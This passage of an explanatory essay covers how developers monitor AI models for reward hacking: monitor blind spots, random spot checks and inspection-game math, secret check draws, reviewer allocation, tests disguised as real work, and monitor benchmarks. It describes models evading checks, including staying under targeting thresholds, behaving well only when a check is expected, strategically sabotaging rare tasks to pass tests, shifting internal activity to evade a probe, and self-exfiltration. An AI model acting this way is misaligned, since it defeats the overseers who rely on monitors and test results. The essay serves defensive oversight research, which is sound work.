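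A monitor corrected against one model may not work for the next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which reward functions learned alongside one model failed to train a new model that started from a different random seed. Its own repaired reward functions mostly succeeded in training new models. But in a simulation of blood-sugar control, performance deteriorated when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new model for the same number of steps as the one used for the repair.

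### How much a stable monitor can miss

Stability means only that retraining on current data would not improve the monitor. Choosing between places A and B by coin toss is stable, but it misses half of the bad behaviour. If the model could use any of ten places, and the developer could watch them equally well but only one at a time, choosing one at random would miss 90%.

A monitor can also be stable because its input leaves out the information it needs. Suppose the earlier judge reads only final answers, and 60% of the solutions with the right answer also have valid reasoning. The judge makes the fewest errors by passing every solution with the right answer, so retraining it on perfect labels doesn't change it.

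When the conditions of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem hold and the data respond weakly to the rule, a stable rule is close to the best one. Without such conditions, this is not guaranteed in general, and Farina and Perdomo note that in some constructed cases a stable rule has the highest performative risk of any rule.

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* raises the same concern about judges that developers update alongside a model. The model and the judge can settle on a new form of reward hacking that the judge does not detect. Error rates would then fall and updates would get smaller, which would look like progress. A developer can't distinguish this from real improvement by checking whether retraining still changes the monitor.

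### Misses that nobody has discovered

Retraining corrects only the misses that appear in the training data with the right labels. If a monitor reads one file format badly, as in the earlier example, and the developer checks only what the monitor flags, the new training data will contain none of the misses, so retraining will not teach the monitor to read the format better.

Labelling new outputs with the monitor's own verdicts doesn't help either. Hardt analyses a similar loop in which a language model learns from a mixture of fresh human text and its own text. By analogy, a monitor retrained only on its own verdicts would never reduce its error. If ground-truth checks supplied 10% of the new labels and its own verdicts supplied the rest, the error would shrink by 10% per round and take about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size.

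Keeping old labels makes the error in this loop fall much more slowly. If the developer adds the same mixture to a growing pool in each round, the error eventually falls in proportion to t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds. Halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling old labels, but all their labels came from the ground-truth labeller. A developer should therefore keep old ground-truth labels and discard the monitor's own verdicts.

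In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automated part of the search for misses. Every five training steps, a language model searched 32 recent answers for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to reward. It could add one penalty at a time to a list, which a judge applied to every answer. In a counselling task, the trained model's score on a separate benchmark ended at 3.84 with these penalties and 3.39 without them.

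The method depends heavily on finding the habits to penalize. Without penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the method running, the share grew in the same way until a penalty that explicitly covered the habit was added. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, but this did not prevent reward hacking.

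Their system drops the penalty for a habit once the habit no longer appears in a sample of answers. This keeps the list short, but the cycle between A and B could restart if a habit returned after its penalty was dropped. The search also finds only habits that a reader can recognise in the text, so it could find a repeated opening word far more easily than a convincing factual error.

Even after developers fix a known error in a monitor, the model may learn a related behavior that the monitor misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a probe of a model's internal activity, built from examples of cheating in earlier training runs. The probe suppressed cheating in new runs, but the model's internal activity still shifted in ways that made cheating harder for the probe to detect, and the low rate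 of cheating alone would not have revealed this shift.

To find such changes, the developer needs correct labels for outputs that the monitor passed, for example from random checks. Without these labels, each new version of the monitor keeps the undiscovered blind spots of the last.

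## Spot checks and tests before relying on a monitor

Random ground-truth checks can supply the correct labels needed for retraining and remove the incentive for misconduct. The developer picks a small share of outputs at random, regardless of the monitor's verdict, and has an expert or a thorough test examine each one. The monitor's errors don't have to be secret, because knowing them doesn't help a model when its output is checked. Choosing at random between two monitors doesn't require secrecy either, but it fails on outputs that both misjudge.

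### How often to check

Suppose a bad output gains the model G if nobody checks it and loses it L if somebody does, both compared with honest work. If the developer checks a share p of outputs, the average return from a bad output is

(1 − p)G − pL.

This is negative when p is greater than G/(G + L). With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the developer must check more than 10% of outputs. With a loss of 99, checking just over 1% is enough.

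The formula assumes that a check always detects a violation when there is one. If checks detect only half of violations, the required rate doubles to 20%. If they detect fewer than 10%, even checking every output won't deter a model with these gains and losses.

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s, which later spread to accounting and environmental protection. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as surely and as soon as possible.

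An inspector who decides case by case whether to check can undermine the deterrence. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model an auditor that gains reward for each violation it catches and loses some for each audit. Suppose a catch adds 1, an audit subtracts 0.1 and false alarms carry no extra penalty. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of outputs are violations, so at equilibrium the model misbehaves 10% of the time. A heavier penalty for violations lowers the equilibrium audit rate but leaves the violation rate at 10%. Training generally does not settle at this equilibrium.

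A developer can avoid this by committing to a check rate in advance. In a talk summarised by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, the game theorist Bernhard von Stengel describes how an inspector can induce legal behaviour through such a commitment, as long as inspections remain. A fixed daily quota can break that condition, because a model that can tell the quota has run out faces no more checks that day. The developer can prevent this by deciding at random, independently each time, whether to check.

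### What a model can lose

In training, the loss L is a lower reward for the output that the developer checked. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. The developer chooses L, and the formula shows whether training will reinforce violations on average.

After release, the model's weights usually stay fixed, and a failed check no longer lowers any reward. Checks can then deter the model only if it acts to avoid consequences it expects, such as the developer stopping its task, removing its permissions or retraining it. The formula does not apply to a model that misbehaves out of habit or by mistake, although checks will still find its errors.

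Deterrence can also fail for a model that does plan ahead. If the model expects the developer to replace it soon anyway, L is close to zero and the required check rate is close to 100%. If the model needs to succeed only once, as when an agent copies itself to an outside computer, G may exceed any possible loss and the check may come too late. The threat of shutdown is also weak if the model would lose only the chance to misbehave again. With a check rate of 1%, such a model gets away with an average of 99 violations before the developer catches one.

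### Rare violations take many checks to find

If 1 output in 1,000 is a violation and the developer checks 1% of outputs, a check finds a violation about once in 100,000 outputs. Over those outputs, the developer makes about 1,000 checks and the model commits about 100 violations.

The developer has about a 37% chance of finding no violations in 100,000 outputs, and needs about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random checks at this rate are therefore slow to detect rare misconduct, and they deter it only if the loss is more than 99 times the gain.

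### Frequent checks with small penalties

The formula suggests that developers can run fewer checks if they raise the penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters against a reward model of about the same size, and used the average score of two larger reward models as the ground truth. When they checked an answer, they replaced the ordinary reward with the ground-truth score, and also subtracted a fine if the ordinary reward model had overrated the answer by more than a tolerated amount.

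The experiment varied the check rate and the fine together, keeping their product at 1. Two language models not used in training then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Check rate | Size of fine | Trained model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | About 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the check rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5), with most of the gain between 2% and 5%. If only the expected fine mattered, the last three rows would be equal. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in training, because a few fined answers dominate each update when fines are rare and very large. Checking 5% of answers without any fine gave 68.0%, so the fines seem to have helped more than the extra ground-truth scores.

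The researchers also tried targeted checks of any answer that the ordinary reward model scored much higher than a reward model from another family did. These gave the best win rate of any partial checking, 73.1%, but they also covered more answers, because the share checked drifted from the intended 5% up to 8.2% as the model changed. Per check, targeted and random checks helped about equally.

A model can learn to stay just under a threshold used to target checks, but random checks give it no threshold to stay under. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers just below the targeting threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random checks. The difference could be due to chance, and all the trained models in the study were small.

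### Keeping the draw secret

The monitor's errors can be public, but the model must not know which outputs the developer will check. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that if this information leaks, the checks no longer deter violations or give a valid estimate of how many there are. A developer who checks 20% of outputs and finds 10 violations can estimate that there were 50 in total. If the model behaves well whenever it expects a check, the developer finds none and estimates zero. Checking more outputs does not make the estimate valid. In a simulation, an agent that always knew when a check was coming attempted violations in 79% of episodes, while the estimated rate was 0%.

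The simplest remedy is to choose which outputs to check after they are final, when the model can no longer react. Some checks have to start earlier, such as those that must stop an action before it takes effect. Small differences in how the system responds can reveal these checks, so the developer needs to test whether the model can tell when it is being checked.

The chance of a check also shouldn't depend entirely on what the model reports about itself. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained which factors had influenced a decision. When reporting more factors led to more auditing, a simulated rational agent left factors out. A minimum audit rate that didn't depend on the report made it truthful again. Five real language models shifted in the same direction, though the paper treats this as only suggestive evidence.

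### Where to send the reviewers

Developers usually ask reviewers to check both flagged and random outputs, and the flagged ones can take up all of the reviewers' time. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs a day, 100 of them bad, and reviewers can check 200.

| Monitor | Flags per day | Share of flags reviewed | Chance that a reviewer sees a given bad output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, with 1% false alarms | 1,089 | 18% | 17% |
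| Catches 95%, with 5% false alarms | 5,090 | 4% | 4% |

The second monitor catches more bad outputs, but a bad output is much less likely to reach a reviewer. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) describes the same effect in the regulation of companies. When human review is the bottleneck, more AI monitoring can overload reviewers instead of deterring misconduct, and the false alarm rate matters as much as how intensively the regulator looks for violations.

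*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Stackelberg security games to assign scarce reviewers. In these games, a defender commits to protecting targets at random with set probabilities, and an attacker sees those probabilities before picking one target. The US Federal Air Marshals Service and Los Angeles airport have used such games to schedule patrols. For AI, the targets could be areas of work such as coding and medicine.

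Suppose an undetected violation does 1 unit of harm in coding and 4 in medicine, and the only reviewer can fully cover one area at a time.

| Share of time on medicine | Harm if the attacker picks coding | Harm if the attacker picks medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

An attacker who knows how the reviewer divides the time will choose the area where the expected harm is greater. That harm is 2.0 if the reviewer splits the time evenly and 1.0 if the reviewer always covers medicine. It is lowest when the reviewer spends 80% of the time on medicine, which makes the expected harm equal in both areas.

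The proposal includes no experiments. It mainly concerns people who might corrupt or exploit AI systems, though the attacker can also represent uncertainty about where failures will occur. The whole allocation depends on the harms, which the proposal describes as hard to estimate, especially for rare disasters.

### Tests that look like real work

A developer can also deter misconduct without any penalty, by using tests that the model cannot distinguish from real tasks. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses a developer who runs a number of such tests on a model that may be misaligned, and releases it only if it behaves well in all of them. Because the model does not remember earlier tests and every task looks the same, a misaligned model has to choose one probability of behaving well for both tests and real tasks.

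Suppose that, once released, a misaligned model gains 9 from behaving badly and loses 1 from behaving well, and that it gets 0 if the developer doesn't release it. It will never behave well more than 90% of the time, because it would then expect to lose more from release than it gained. With N tests, the model does best by behaving well with probability 0.9 × N/(N + 1).

| Number of tests | How often the model behaves well | Chance that it passes every test |
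|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

The tests catch most misaligned models. Any models they miss still behave well most of the time, because they had to do so to pass.

The result changes if the model loses nothing by behaving well. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant that takes 1,000 tests and then does 10,000 real tasks. The developer initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant sabotaged a fixed 1% of tasks, passing every test would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

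A strategic assistant would instead sabotage about 1 task in 1,000. It would have about a 37% chance of passing, after which it would sabotage about 10 real tasks. A developer who sees it pass should still put the chance of misalignment at about 27%. More tests would hardly change the assistant's chance of passing, but they would force it to sabotage fewer real tasks.

Both analyses depend on how well the tests imitate real work. A misaligned model that can always tell tests from real work behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, so the tests provide no evidence of its intentions. If the model has only partial clues, Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still expose it, provided every clue that appears in real work also appears regularly in tests. But if some clue appears only in real work, the model can behave well until it encounters that clue, and Kovařík and colleagues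 show that adding tests may then make no difference. A developer therefore needs to identify the features that distinguish real tasks and build them into the tests. This may be getting harder, given the signs described earlier that newer models recognise evaluations.

If the model remembers its earlier tests, the developer can keep it uncertain whether the next task is a test by choosing the number of tests at random, but must commit to that plan. Chen and colleagues prove that without this commitment, the tests are useless against a model with memory. After the largest possible number of tests, the model can infer that the next task is real, and a developer who anticipates this has no reason to trust a pass.

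### What a fixed set of samples can show

The tests described so far examine the model, but a developer also has to test the monitor. Most published monitor tests use a fixed set of samples. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples. Each pair of samples had one bad and one good output for the same task. The samples covered safety and permission violations, answers swayed by flattery or misleading hints, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task.

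Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Requiring monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts reduced misses on safety and permission violations but sharply increased false alarms. Monitors mostly failed to notice when a hint had swayed an answer, whether or not they had to quote evidence.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Qwen monitor with 4 billion parameters on various kinds of misbehaviour, none of which was specification gaming.

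| Training data | Misses on insecure code | Misses on specification gaming in code | False alarms on specification gaming in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 49% | 35% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 86% | 6% |
| Swayed answers to questions | 21% | 7% | 89% |
| All kinds together | 0% | 70% | 7% |

A developer who tested the second monitor only on insecure code would consider it perfect, although it misses most specification gaming. Misses and false alarms need to be measured together, because a monitor can catch nearly everything by flagging nearly everything, as the third one does. The detection rate minus the false alarm rate is 16 points for the untrained monitor and 23 for the one trained on all kinds, so the latter separates good code from bad slightly better, even though it misses more.

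The benchmark can't show how these rates would change once a model adapts to a monitor, because its samples don't change in response to the monitor.

The usual statistical guarantee has the same limit. If a monitor misses a share r of bad outputs, the chance of seeing no misses in n independently sampled bad outputs is about e^(−rn), which is 5% when rn is 3. A developer who sees no misses in n samples can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 samples.

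This holds only if the samples are random draws from the bad outputs the monitor will face. If a test designer picked familiar cases, or the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, the result applies only to the cases tested. The monitor in the earlier example, which reads one file format badly, could miss nothing in 1,000 samples if none of them used that format.

The same calculation applies to violations in tests, where a clean result is compatible with a violation rate of up to 3 in 1,000. This bound holds even for Kovařík and colleagues' strategic assistant, because the assistant cannot tell tests from real work. But the assistant has picked a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, which is low enough to pass.

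### Letting the model react

To learn how a monitor performs against a model that adapts, the developer has to let a copy of the model adapt to it. A reactive test has four main parts:

1. **A stated budget.** The developer trains the copy with the monitor's verdict as its reward and reports how much training it received and how far it drifted from the starting model. Wang and colleagues' runs are a useful template. Each lasted 600 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step, or about 307,000 answers in total.
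2. **Rates before and after.** The developer measures misses and false alarms at the start, at regular intervals and at the end. The fooled fraction described earlier makes it possible to compare monitors that start with different miss rates.
3. **Results by kind of case.** An average can hide a blind spot, whether it causes misses or false alarms.
4. **A check kept out of training.** An answer key or a second monitor that never affects the copy shows whether the outputs really improved, as in Zhou's comparison of a judge's pass rate with the true accuracy.

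A second copy of the model, trained on ground-truth rewards, can serve as a comparison for the copy trained against the monitor. If the monitor's miss rate rises equally for both, the remaining mistakes may just be harder to spot, but a rise only in the copy trained against the monitor means that copy has learned to exploit it.

The final miss rate shows only what one copy found within one budget, so a longer run or a stronger model may push it higher. Some of the frozen judges described earlier took much longer than 50 steps to fool, so a 50-step test would have made them look much safer than they were. The sample size matters too, because even if the monitor catches all 30 bad outputs of one kind, its miss rate on that kind could still be as high as about 10%.

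Training a copy mainly tests what a model can learn from rewards. To test whether it can plan around the monitor, the developer can also describe the monitor to a copy that has not had this training and ask it to get bad outputs through. Neither test can rule out bad behaviour that the ground-truth check cannot detect, as Mahran's theory implies. Kovařík and colleagues make the same point with the example of a model that can do harm in a way nobody can distinguish from good behaviour, and that would always prefer doing this harm to behaving well.

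### Repeating a test without giving it away

Each new version of a model or monitor needs a new test, and every test can reveal something about the next one. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem for public benchmarks. The strategic party is the company that trains the AI model and wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company can concentrate on those and neglect everything else. If the evaluator instead draws tasks at random and the company can't predict them, the company does better by improving broadly.

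The evaluator also has to decide how many tasks, k, to draw in each round. A larger k makes the score more precise, because its variance is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of scores between tasks. But it also shows the company more of what the evaluator tends to test. After t rounds, the company has seen kt tasks, and the limit on how far it can drift from what society needs grows with

kt / (kt + F),

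where F is the number of possible tasks. If the evaluator never changes the mix of tasks it draws from, the company eventually learns that mix.

The evaluator can counter this by correcting gaps in the mix as users and auditors report them. If the correction shifts a share ρ of the mix in each round, old observations lose their value and the long-run cost per round is roughly

σ²/k + k/(ρF + k).

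With 1,000 possible tasks, a correction of 10% per round and σ of 0.5, the combined penalty for imprecision and leakage is about 0.26 for one task, 0.10 for five and 0.34 for fifty, so five is close to the best choice. The formula is a rule of thumb that weights imprecision and leakage equally, and an evaluator who needs precise scores would draw more tasks.

Truong and colleagues also ran a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a public benchmark of exam questions. Without corrections, the company's model drifted further from the ideal throughout the 200 rounds, and it drifted faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With corrections, the drift peaked and then declined.

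The same trade-off probably applies to a developer who tests a monitor repeatedly. Drawing fresh samples from the same source slows the leak of information about the tests but doesn't stop it, because the people and models involved still learn what the source tends to contain. The developer also has to add new kinds of cases, and can find good ones among the misses that random checks catch in real use.
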